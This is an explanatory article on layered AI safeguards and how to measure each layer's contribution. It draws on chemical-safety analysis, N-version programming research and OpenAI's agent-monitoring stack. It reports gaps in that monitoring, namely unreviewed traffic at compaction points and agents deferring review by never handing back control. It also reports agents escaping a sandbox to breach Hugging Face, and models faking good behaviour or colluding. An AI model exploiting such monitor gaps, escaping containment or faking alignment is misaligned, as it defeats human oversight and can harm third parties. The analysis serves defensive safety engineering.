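# How Layered Safeguards Interact and How to Measure What Each Layer Contributes

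## What a layered safeguard is and why a layer's contribution is ambiguous

A layered safeguard is a series of separate protections, called layers, around one AI system, arranged so that a harmful case that gets past one layer may still be caught by another. All the layers of one system, working together in a stated order, make up its stack. Engineers in other fields call this approach defence in depth. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it against both people who try to misuse the models and misbehaviour by the models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that with several layers the company depends less on any single safeguard, and if one fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff in time to step in.

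A company that pays for five layers would like to know how much each one contributes, as would a customer who hears that a certain filter blocks 80% of attacks. Even if that figure is accurate, it may not measure how much harm the filter prevents alongside the other four layers.

### Kinds of layer and ways to connect them

When someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, an input filter, usually a small model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless, checks the request first. If the request gets through, the chatbot itself may refuse, because its developers trained it to. This trained refusal is also a layer, although it sits inside the model and is harder to switch off than a filter. An output classifier then checks the answer and can catch what an input filter is unlikely to, such as a dangerous answer to a question that looked innocent. Human review comes last, often after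 the event and usually for cases that software has flagged, because people are too slow and too expensive to read everything.

The simplest way to combine safeguard layers is the veto rule, which blocks a request if any layer flags it. A harmful request then succeeds only if every layer misses it. The drawback is that any one layer can block a harmless request by mistake.

The other common arrangement is the routed stage, a layer that receives only cases that earlier layers forward, usually the uncertain ones. Routing saves money because a cheap check covers all the traffic and an expensive one (a large model or a person) covers only the small part that looked suspicious. But a routed stage cannot catch harmful cases that earlier layers don't forward.

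### OpenAI's monitoring as an example

Large developers now use routing to monitor their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four monitoring layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. The harmful cases are agents that deceive, act without authorisation or manipulate a test. These layers mostly raise alarms rather than block anything, so "stopping" a case means that somebody finds out in time.

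Layer 0 consists of activation probes, lightweight classifiers that check the model's internal numerical activity for worrying patterns. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepted that this would cause false alarms. Everything the probes flag goes to Layer 1. A random 5% of the remaining traffic goes there too, because OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

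Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. Anything suspicious goes to Layer 2, an investigative agent that can read the watched agent's whole history, reconstruct the order of events and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI runs one version of Layer 2 for security incidents that may call for intervention and another for behaviour that only deserves study. Layer 3, which OpenAI uses only for sensitive work such as training runs, compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person.

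NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the stack varies by workload. The most advanced training runs, and OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent Codex, skip the probes and start at Layer 1. Where a workload skips Layer 3, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly. The version that monitors outside customers does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers, but it can pause a conversation where the product supports it. The probes therefore contribute nothing to the safety of internal Codex traffic, and any figure for what they add has to be reported with the workload it refers to.

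A harmful case that the probes miss has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching Layer 1 through the random sample. Even a flawless reviewer there would catch only about one in twenty of these cases, because it would never receive the rest.

OpenAI has published some results for the chain as a whole. It replayed recorded behaviour from a July 2026 incident in which agents running an internal research model escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the replay, the current system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the recorded breach of Hugging Face. In a live case in September, monitors flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it finding a route to the internet, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. These results are encouraging, though OpenAI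 already knew about the July incident when it strengthened the system. They also measure every layer at once, so they can't be used to work out how much worse the outcome would have been without, say, the probes. Diario TI adds that OpenAI's text gives no numerical detection rates.

### Miss rates and the cases behind them

A layer's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer in the stack lets through, which under the veto rule is the share that does harm. A false alarm is a harmless case that a layer or a stack blocks or, in a monitoring system, reports.

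Any miss rate depends on which cases the tester counts. Testers usually count the cases they give the layer, but some real traffic never reaches it. For example, METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August 2026. They found, as Diario TI reported, that around 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the monitor skipped the points where an agent compresses its earlier work to free up space. The monitor also started only when the agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off its review indefinitely. The exercise was a pilot, OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential, and the company has since fixed most of the weaknesses.

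Suppose that 10% of harmful cases never reach a monitor, and that the monitor misses 10% of those it examines. Its overall miss rate is 19% (10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%), nearly double what a test of the monitor alone would show. The Hugging Face incident was an extreme case because it began during internal cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors. The miss rate for those agents was therefore 100%.

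### Two layers and a hundred attacks

Suppose two layers, A and B, both examine every attack under the veto rule. Out of 100 attacks, A alone stops 90 and B alone stops 80, so their miss rates are 10% and 20%.

To find out what they stop together, one more piece of information is necessary: how B performs on the particular attacks that beat A. The most convenient assumption is independence, the condition that one layer's miss makes the other's neither more nor less likely. B then stops 80% of the attacks that get past A, just as it stops 80% of attacks in general. Ten attacks get past A, B stops eight of them, and two get through. The joint miss rate is 10% × 20% = 2%, and the stack stops 98. Under the same assumption, all 100 attacks fall into four groups:

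| | B stops | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| **A misses** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If B is the only layer, it prevents 80 attacks, which is its solo contribution. If A is already there, B prevents eight more, which is its last-in contribution. Both numbers correctly measure what B contributes. They differ by the 72 attacks that either layer would have stopped alone, and the table doesn't determine which layer should get credit for those.

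Likewise, A prevents 90 attacks alone but only 18 when added to B. The layers' solo contributions add up to 170, more than the 100 attacks attempted. Their contributions when added last add up to only 26, although the pair stopped 98. Several rules can divide the remaining 72 between the layers, and they give different answers.

B stops 80% of the attacks that reach it, whether it works alone or behind A. Alone, it stops 80 of 100 attacks, and behind A it stops eight of ten. In both cases, B cuts the number of successful attacks to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

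In symbols, write m_A and m_B for the two miss rates and m_AB for the joint miss rate. The absolute contribution of B behind A is the drop in the share of attacks that succeed:

m_A − m_AB

The relative contribution is that drop as a fraction of what A let through:

(m_A − m_AB) / m_A = 1 − m_AB / m_A

If layers A and B miss attacks independently, the fraction that both miss, m_AB, equals m_A × m_B. B's absolute contribution is then m_A × (1 − m_B), which shrinks as A improves. Its relative contribution is 1 − m_B, which does not depend on A. For example, if B stops 80% of the attacks that get past A, it would stop 40 more out of 100 when A stops 50, but less than one more on average when A stops 99. If the misses are correlated, the relative contribution depends on A as well.

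Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone justifying B's running costs in this stack needs the absolute figure, because those costs pay for eight prevented attacks per hundred. Someone considering moving B to another product, behind a different first layer, would find the 80% more useful, provided the layers are independent there too.

The absolute figure can also make a late layer look less useful than it is. If an attacker can retry without limit, and each attempt independently has the same chance of success, he needs ten attempts on average to get past A and 50 to get past A and B together. By stopping eight more attacks per hundred, B makes him need five times as many attempts, which may be enough for somebody to notice him.

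### False alarms add up

The same two layers also block some harmless requests, say 1% for A and 2% for B. Under the veto rule a harmless request has to pass both layers, and if their false alarms are independent, the chance of that is 99% × 98% = 97.02%. The stack therefore blocks 2.98% of harmless requests, close to the sum of 3%. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, A blocks 100, B blocks 200, and both block only two. More overlap would lower this rate: if B's false alarms included all of A's, the stack would block only 2%.

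Blocking three per cent of harmless requests produces many false alarms, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. If ten requests in 10,000 are attacks, the stack stops nearly all ten and blocks about 298 harmless ones, roughly thirty for each attack. When a person has to review each alarm, the number of false alarms soon limits the whole system. Diario TI reported that false alarms keep OpenAI from running its alerts around the clock for all workloads. Only alerts from its most advanced training runs can wake a responder at any hour. Most other alerts wait for working hours, and the company has turned them off for internal Codex traffic. A layer that raises too many alarms can therefore leave the stack without human review, its last layer, for part of the day.

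Routing reverses this trade-off, producing fewer false alarms but stopping fewer attacks. If B receives only the cases that A flags and makes the final decision on them, a harmless request causes a false alarm only if both layers wrongly flag it. Under independence, this happens to 1% × 2% of harmless requests, or two in 10,000. But the system now stops an attack only when both layers catch it, so it stops the 72 attacks in the top left of the table, compared with 98 under the veto rule. This is a good reason to tune the first layer of a routed system to catch as many attacks as possible, as OpenAI did with its probes, and to leave the later layers to sort out the false alarms.

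The figure of 98 assumes that A and B fail independently and that each performs in the stack as it did in separate tests. People disagree about how far to trust these assumptions. Some think they are close enough to the truth for an engineer to measure each layer alone and multiply the miss rates. Others think layers share their failures, so an attack that beats one layer is more likely than usual to beat the next. This worry is greater where developers build the monitors from their own internal models, a practice noted in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). A third group thinks layers change each other's work so much, through what they forward, block or leave for later, that only a test of the assembled stack gives a reliable figure.

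## The view that layers' miss rates can be multiplied

Chemical engineers have multiplied the failure rates of safeguards since the 1990s, using a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Its rules for multiplying them are stricter than any in common use for AI. According to AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, companies developed LOPA as a quick way to assess risk, with cautious rules and estimates that only need to be right to the nearest factor of ten.

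An analyst starts with an initiating event, the fault that would lead to an accident if nothing intervened, and estimates how often it happens. The rest is multiplication, as in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, a paper from 2025 on how reliable safety equipment needs to be:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that one layer fails when it is needed, the engineering equivalent of a miss rate. A layer with a p of 0.1 makes the accident ten times rarer.

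### A vessel that overfills

Beedle (2020), in *Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA*, describes a vessel that can burst if it fills up with flammable liquid. Two faults can overfill it. The automatic level control fails dangerously about once in ten years. An operator who fills the vessel by hand at start-up makes an error one time in ten, which comes to 0.2 errors a year with two start-ups a year.

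Three layers are meant to keep these faults from bursting the vessel: an alarm for a high liquid level, a controller that vents excess pressure, and a mechanical relief valve. The analyst also includes the chance that somebody is close enough to be killed.

| Cause | Times a year | Alarm fails | Pressure control fails | Relief valve fails | Person nearby | Fatal accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
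| Level control fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Operator error | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.00002 |

The total is 0.00012 fatal accidents a year, or one in about 8,300 years. The company in the example wants no more than one in a million years, so it needs another layer, an automatic trip that fails at most once in 120 demands.

Beedle enters 1 under "Alarm fails" and "Pressure control fails" when the level control fails, which gives those layers no credit. He does this because the alarm comes from the same level controller and the pressure controller runs on the same control system. If he had entered the usual 0.1 for both, the total would have been about a sixth as large. When the cause is an operator's error, both layers get full credit because the error doesn't break them.

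Some analysts would be stricter still. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and companies wrote after the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, has as its simplest rule that a person whose mistake started the trouble gets no credit for answering the alarm. If the same operator fills both roles at Beedle's vessel, the alarm's 0.1 also becomes 1, and the total rises to 0.0003.

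### What a layer needs to earn credit

Under the fuel storage guidance, a protection counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer can detect the danger, work out what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. An alarm alone doesn't qualify, because somebody has to hear it and have a working valve to close.

An independent layer shares no sensor, valve or operator with another layer or with the initiating event. The COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator for major chemical hazards, applied this to petrol tanks in a draft standard. *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* states that the automatic overfill protection should be physically and electrically separate from the gauge that operators use to fill the tank. In a talk, specialists at the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace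 regulator, said they would refuse credit for an operator's response that relies on the ordinary control system's sensor, or for an operator who is busy with other things (HSE, 2016).

An auditable layer is tested regularly, with the results recorded, because equipment degrades. The guidance also warns that manufacturers may have measured their failure rates in ideal conditions, and that the same part can do considerably worse on site. An AI filter can likewise do worse in use than on its vendor's benchmark.

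The part of the guidance most useful for AI is about people who check each other's work. Suppose one worker opens a valve and tells a second worker which valve to check. The second can confirm that it is open without noticing that it is the wrong valve. If both read the same faulty instruction, the guidance gives the check no value. The analyst has to explain what would let the checker notice an error that the first person missed. The analyst has a decent answer for an output classifier, because it reads the chatbot's reply, which didn't exist when the input filter ran. The answer is much weaker for a second input filter trained on much the same examples as the first.

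### The Swiss cheese model

Most people outside engineering know the argument for layers from the psychologist James Reason's picture of Swiss cheese. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, argued that disasters such as Chernobyl needed several causes to coincide, none of them enough alone. He wrote that in a highly protected system, the chance that one isolated action gets through all the layers is "vanishingly small". Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared the layers to slices of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm normally follows only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment.

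The Swiss cheese model can easily be read as illustrating the product rule. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes holes that open and close at random, with harm occurring when they align by chance. If the holes did move randomly and independently, the chance of alignment would be the product of the separate chances of a hole in each layer.

Reason's own 2000 article has no formula for multiplying miss rates, and he wrote there that mishaps are far from random and tend to recur in patterns. Some holes, such as understaffing or alarms that nobody trusts, last for years because they come from decisions by designers and managers, and one bad decision can weaken several layers. At Chernobyl, the test plan required the operators to switch off the emergency cooling, and they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences as well. Multiplying the failure rates of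 the separate safety systems would have given a very small probability that they would all fail, without accounting for the operators disabling them during the same test.

### The same arithmetic in AI security

Verma et al. (2024) apply the hopeful reading of Reason's work to AI in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them. They cite Reason and recommend stacking several filters, together with defences trained into the model, because the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated". That is a reasonable guess, but they don't measure whether it holds, and they note that few earlier studies had proposed layered defences for language models.

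Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) multiply miss rates in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. For direct prompt injections, in which a user types an instruction meant to override the chatbot's rules, they assume that the model refuses 60%, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. The share that gets past all three is then 40% × 30% × 50%, or 6%. They make clear that the detection rates are illustrative. A simulation with 2,000 requests of each type came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula, but it also assumes that the layers fail independently, so it confirms only the multiplication.

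They also report results for indirect injections, in which the hostile instruction is in a document that the chatbot retrieves. The model alone lets 80% of these through. The input classifier, which doesn't check retrieved documents, lowers that only to 76%, and the output filter to 42%. Most of the remaining protection comes from a quarantine, where a separate model with no permissions reads untrusted documents and passes on a summary. With it, 4.2% get through. The model and both filters stop none of the requests for files that the user has no right to see, but a permission check on each document stops 98% of them.

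### Why measure layers one at a time

An engineer can learn a lot from this exercise even if the final percentages are wrong. For example, an engineer who relied on the input classifier to stop indirect injections would learn that it stops almost none of them, which testing the whole stack and getting 4.2% would not reveal.

Testing five layers separately also takes only five tests, while testing every possible combination of them takes 31. When a company replaces one layer, it can test the new one and redo the multiplication.

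Multiplying helps most when failures are rare. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, 1,000 test attacks will produce about ten misses for each layer, enough for a rough estimate. If the layers are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both, so a tester would need about 100,000 attacks to see ten joint misses. Beedle's company can't check its target directly, because that would mean running its vessel for a million years. For very safe systems, multiplying is often the only way to estimate the overall failure rate.

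Engineers can also make independence more likely by design, as with the separate wiring on a fuel tank. An AI developer can pair a classifier that reads text with a permission check written in ordinary code, train two classifiers on different data, or have different teams build them. A layer that works differently may be especially good at catching what the other misses, and then multiplying the miss rates overstates how much gets past both.

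The figures from Darapaneni and colleagues show how multiplying average miss rates can overstate the joint miss rate. Suppose half of all attacks are direct injections and half are attempts to fetch forbidden files. The input classifier misses 30% of the injections and all of the file requests, an average of 65%. The permission check misses all of the injections and 2% of the file requests, an average of 51%. Multiplying the averages gives a joint miss rate of 33%, but the true figure is 16%, because each layer catches most of the attacks the other misses. Anyone who multiplies miss rates should therefore do it separately for each type of attack, as the book does.

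### The assumption behind the product

Multiplying two layers' miss rates gives their combined miss rate only if the layers are independent, meaning that layer B misses the same share of the attacks that get past layer A as it does of attacks in general. Both miss rates also have to refer to the same population of attacks. Low miss rates or different vendors don't establish either condition.

A small shared weakness can do a lot of damage to the estimate. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability that one common cause defeats both barriers, q_cc, from the probabilities q₁ and q₂ that they fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail is then

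q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

If q₁ and q₂ are both 1% and there is no common cause, both barriers fail together once in 10,000 times. If a common cause also disables both once in 1,000 times, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. Improving either barrier's own reliability would hardly help, because about 10 of those 11 joint failures come from the common cause.

Careful defenders of the product rule don't count every layer when layers share a cause of failure. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a guidance note from the consultancy Primatech, advises counting only one of two such layers. The cautious choice is to count the less reliable one, though the note also allows counting the one that has to act first.

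Suppose the input classifier and the output filter in the 6% example come from the same underlying model. Counting only the output filter gives a miss rate of 40% × 50% = 20%, and counting only the input classifier gives 40% × 30% = 12%. Even 12% is an upper limit if the model's refusals are independent of the input classifier and each layer works as well in the stack as in its test, because the classifier and the filter can't both miss more often than the better one misses alone.

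Disallowing credit can be very wasteful. In the example with the common cause, counting one barrier gives a failure rate of about 1.1%, ten times the true figure. Beedle makes the same complaint about his vessel, arguing that a breakdown of the whole control system would probably shut down most of the plant, including the flow into the vessel, and that a fault in just the two controllers is extremely unlikely if they sit on separate circuit cards. Giving the pressure controller its usual 0.1 would let the company buy a trip that fails once in 30 demands instead of once in 120. When dependence matters and the analyst wants a better number, *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* recommends fault tree analysis, which models the connections between failures explicitly but takes more expertise.

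The remedy depends on knowing which layers are connected, which is much harder for AI than for a chemical plant, where an engineer can find a shared valve on a drawing. Darapaneni and colleagues list shared weaknesses that no drawing would show, such as two models from the same family that can be fooled by the same trick, or two filters that can't read Telugu typed in Latin letters. They still think it is right to start with the product of the miss rates, then run tests to measure the correlations it leaves out. Some attacks may also be harder for every layer to catch, even when the layers share no parts. Finding out requires running the layers on the same attacks and counting how often they miss together, as researchers have done for simple rules paired with AI judges.

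## The view that layers share their failures

People who hold that layers share their failures expect some attacks to be hard for every layer, so they think the product of the layers' miss rates underestimates the share of attacks that get past all of them.

### What correlation adds to the joint miss rate

Call the two miss rates p and q. If φ is the correlation between the layers' misses, then

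joint miss rate = p × q + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first part is the product rule. The rest is the covariance, the gap between the true joint miss rate and the product. The square root rescales that gap so that φ stays between −1 and 1. The formula follows from the definition of φ, so it holds for any two layers that receive the same attacks. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write the formula with the covariance in place of φ in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of research on running several versions of a program side by side.

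For layers A and B, which miss 10% and 20% of attacks, the square root is 0.12. Every 0.1 of φ adds 1.2 percentage points to the 2% that the product rule predicts. At a φ of 0.3, the stack lets through 5.6% of attacks, nearly three times the prediction. The worst case is 10%, when B misses everything A misses and so adds nothing. That happens at a φ of only 0.67, because two layers with different miss rates can't miss exactly the same attacks. So B may add nothing even when φ is well below 1.

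Correlation distorts the estimate most when misses are rare. The table shows two equally good layers with a φ of only 0.1.

| Each layer misses | Product rule predicts | Both miss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 times |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 101 times |

When both layers have the same miss rate p, B misses a share p + φ(1 − p) of the attacks that get past A. This share is at least φ, however small p is. With φ at 0.1, B stops at most 90% of the attacks that get past A, even if it stops 99.9% of all attacks.

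### Why separately built layers miss together

The theory comes from software for aircraft and other systems that must not fail. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes, so that multiplying the versions' failure rates would give the chance of them failing together.

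Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this doesn't follow, even if the teams do work separately. They imagined the population of programmers who might have written the program and gave each input a number θ, the share of those programmers whose version would fail on it. Littlewood and colleagues call θ the difficulty of the input.

Now pick two versions at random. On any one input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ². Over all inputs, the chance is the average of θ², and for any set of numbers

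average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The average of θ is the failure rate of a typical version, so the product rule predicts the square of that average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to two classifiers that separate teams build to catch attacks on a chatbot. Suppose half of all attacks are easy to spot and half are hard:

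| | Share of attacks | Each classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| **Hard** | 50% | 38% | 14.44% |
| **All** | 100% | 20% | 7.24% |

The product rule predicts that 4% of attacks get past both classifiers, but 7.24% do. The extra 3.24 points are the variance in miss rate across attacks, because each half of the attacks has a miss rate 18 points from the 20% average, and 0.18² is 0.0324. Dividing 0.0324 by 0.2 × 0.8 gives a correlation (φ) of about 0.20 between the two classifiers' misses.

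Out of 100 attacks, 20 get past the first classifier, and 19 of those are hard. The second classifier therefore receives much harder attacks than it did in its own test, and it misses 36% of them instead of 20%. This happens even though neither classifier has changed and they share no components.

A tester who knew which attacks were hard could multiply the miss rates within each half and get exactly 7.24%. Multiplying separately for each type of attack, as Darapaneni and colleagues do, helps for the same reason. But it works fully only if the attacks within a type are equally hard, and a tester may not know what makes an attack hard until some have got through.

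When failures are rare, the product rule can greatly underestimate how often versions fail together. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical safety program that faces only five kinds of situation, one of which makes up 99% of cases and never causes any version to fail. An average version fails 0.58% of the time. The product rule predicts that two versions fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. If one version fails, the other also fails nearly two times in three.

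Eckhardt and Lee used invented figures as well, because nobody had measured how difficulty varies in real software. In one of their cases, an average version fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. With the spread of difficulty they assumed, getting below that rate took seventeen versions.

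Their result is an average over all the pairs of versions that programmers might have written. A particular pair can do better than the average, and may even fail on entirely different inputs. An engineer therefore has good reason to expect correlation between two filters, but can measure it only by testing them together.

### Layers that find different attacks difficult

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population of programmers, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let each version come from its own development method, with its own difficulty for each input, θ_A or θ_B. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of θ_A and θ_B, which, unlike a variance, can be negative.

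Suppose the company replaces its second classifier with a layer that misses 38% of the easy attacks and only 2% of the hard ones. The new layer still misses 20% overall, but only 0.76% of attacks get past both layers, about a fifth of what the product rule predicts. The φ is −0.20. Failures of the permission check and the input classifier in the example from Darapaneni and colleagues were also negatively correlated.

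Such a neat reversal is unusual. A more realistic replacement might miss 15% of the easy attacks and 25% of the hard ones. Then 4.9% get past both layers, which is worse than the product rule predicts but much better than 7.24%. Littlewood and colleagues expect something like this in practice, because different teams and methods always find somewhat different things difficult. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller did find one in experimental data, but the data came from a rather contrived study of planted errors.

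A layer also has to be reasonably good, however different it is from the others. Suppose the replacement misses 90% of the easy attacks and 50% of the hard ones. Its weaknesses are the opposite of the first classifier's, yet 10.4% of attacks get past both, more than would get past two ordinary classifiers.

For larger stacks under the veto rule, Littlewood and Miller proved that spreading the layers evenly over the available methods is best if the methods are otherwise equally good. For example, five layers split two, two and one among three methods are better than five split three, one and one. An even spread may not be best when the layers decide by majority vote.

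### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a direct test of independence. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before it was included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

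Six of the versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. All of the shared faults occurred at both universities, so they weren't a product of one university's teaching. The most experienced real-time programmer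 in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and some of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote them at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics blamed a "casual programming process" and thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They said that in their own study of six versions, only one pair of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance was identical.

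Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because some of the faults that made their versions fail together looked unrelated and were in different parts of the program. The critics had not published how often their own six versions failed on the same input. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA study of 20 versions, whose programmers followed a method close to the critics' own. That study, whose team included one of the critics, reached the same conclusion about independence as Knight and Leveson.

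Knight and Leveson are more convincing than their critics on whether independence is a safe assumption. The critics may still be right that a stricter process would reduce the correlation, but nobody had run the controlled comparison needed to show it. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one program they tested.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used five agent tools, 23 models from several developers and three programming languages. Of the resulting versions, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle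 that contains them.

Changing the language or the agent often made no difference. In 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, both versions sometimes failed, and in 81 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. These results come from only one small program, and some of the other faults came from an ambiguous specification. Still, a company that buys filters from two vendors shouldn't assume that they make different mistakes, especially if AI wrote both.

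### The beta factor

Engineers who can't run a million joint tests often use a shortcut called the beta factor, or β. It is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause that also defeats the other layers. For two similar layers that each miss a share p,

joint miss rate ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first part covers the shared cause, and the second covers coincidences. If each layer misses 1% and β is 10%, the joint miss rate is about 0.108%. This is close to the 0.109% in the earlier table for a φ of 0.1, because β and φ are nearly equal when misses are rare. In the earlier example of two barriers with a common cause, β is about 9%.

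A tester calculates φ after counting joint misses, whereas an analyst can choose β beforehand, based on experience with similar equipment and a review of what the layers have in common. β is therefore useful where joint failures are too rare to observe, but its accuracy depends on the analyst's judgement. Choosing β is harder for two AI filters than for two pumps, because engineers have much less evidence of how AI filters fail together.

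Even a small β sets a minimum joint miss rate that extra layers can't lower. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. With a β of 10%, all ten fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred million times as often as under independence. Two layers already bring the rate down to 1.8%, so the other eight add little. This simple version of the method assumes that the shared cause defeats all ten layers, so it is too pessimistic where a cause affects only some of them.

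### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

Dung and Mai ask which causes the main techniques for making AI models safe have in common. They concentrate on how developers train and design models, and leave out monitoring and other protections around a finished model. They consider seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
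- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses an AI that follows written principles to do some or all of the rating.
- Weak-to-strong training teaches a capable model from the judgements of a less capable supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and changes them.
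- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into pieces that weaker AIs can do, then train a stronger AI on the combined results.

For each technique they judge whether it could fail under each of seven conditions. These are the results in their table:

| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
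|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or weaker performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
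| Training on one narrow bad habit makes a model misbehave widely | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training could fail under the same six conditions, and RLHF under five of those six. All three are cheap and fit easily into current training, so companies are most likely to stack them. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the conditions but are expensive, and a company racing its competitors may not pay for them.

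Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory, and some entries in their table are doubtful. For example, the table doesn't count faked good behaviour or collusion as failure conditions for iterated amplification, but their text does. The entries also aren't miss rates, so two techniques that could fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail together whenever it occurs.

Eckhardt and Lee's model shows why the overlaps matter anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI model has learned to fake good behaviour. If it has, each of two techniques fails half the time, and if it hasn't, each fails 1% of the time. Each technique then fails 5.9% of the time overall, and the product rule predicts that both fail 0.35% of the time. The true figure is 2.5%, about seven times higher, even if the techniques work in different ways.

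### Readable reasoning as a shared dependency

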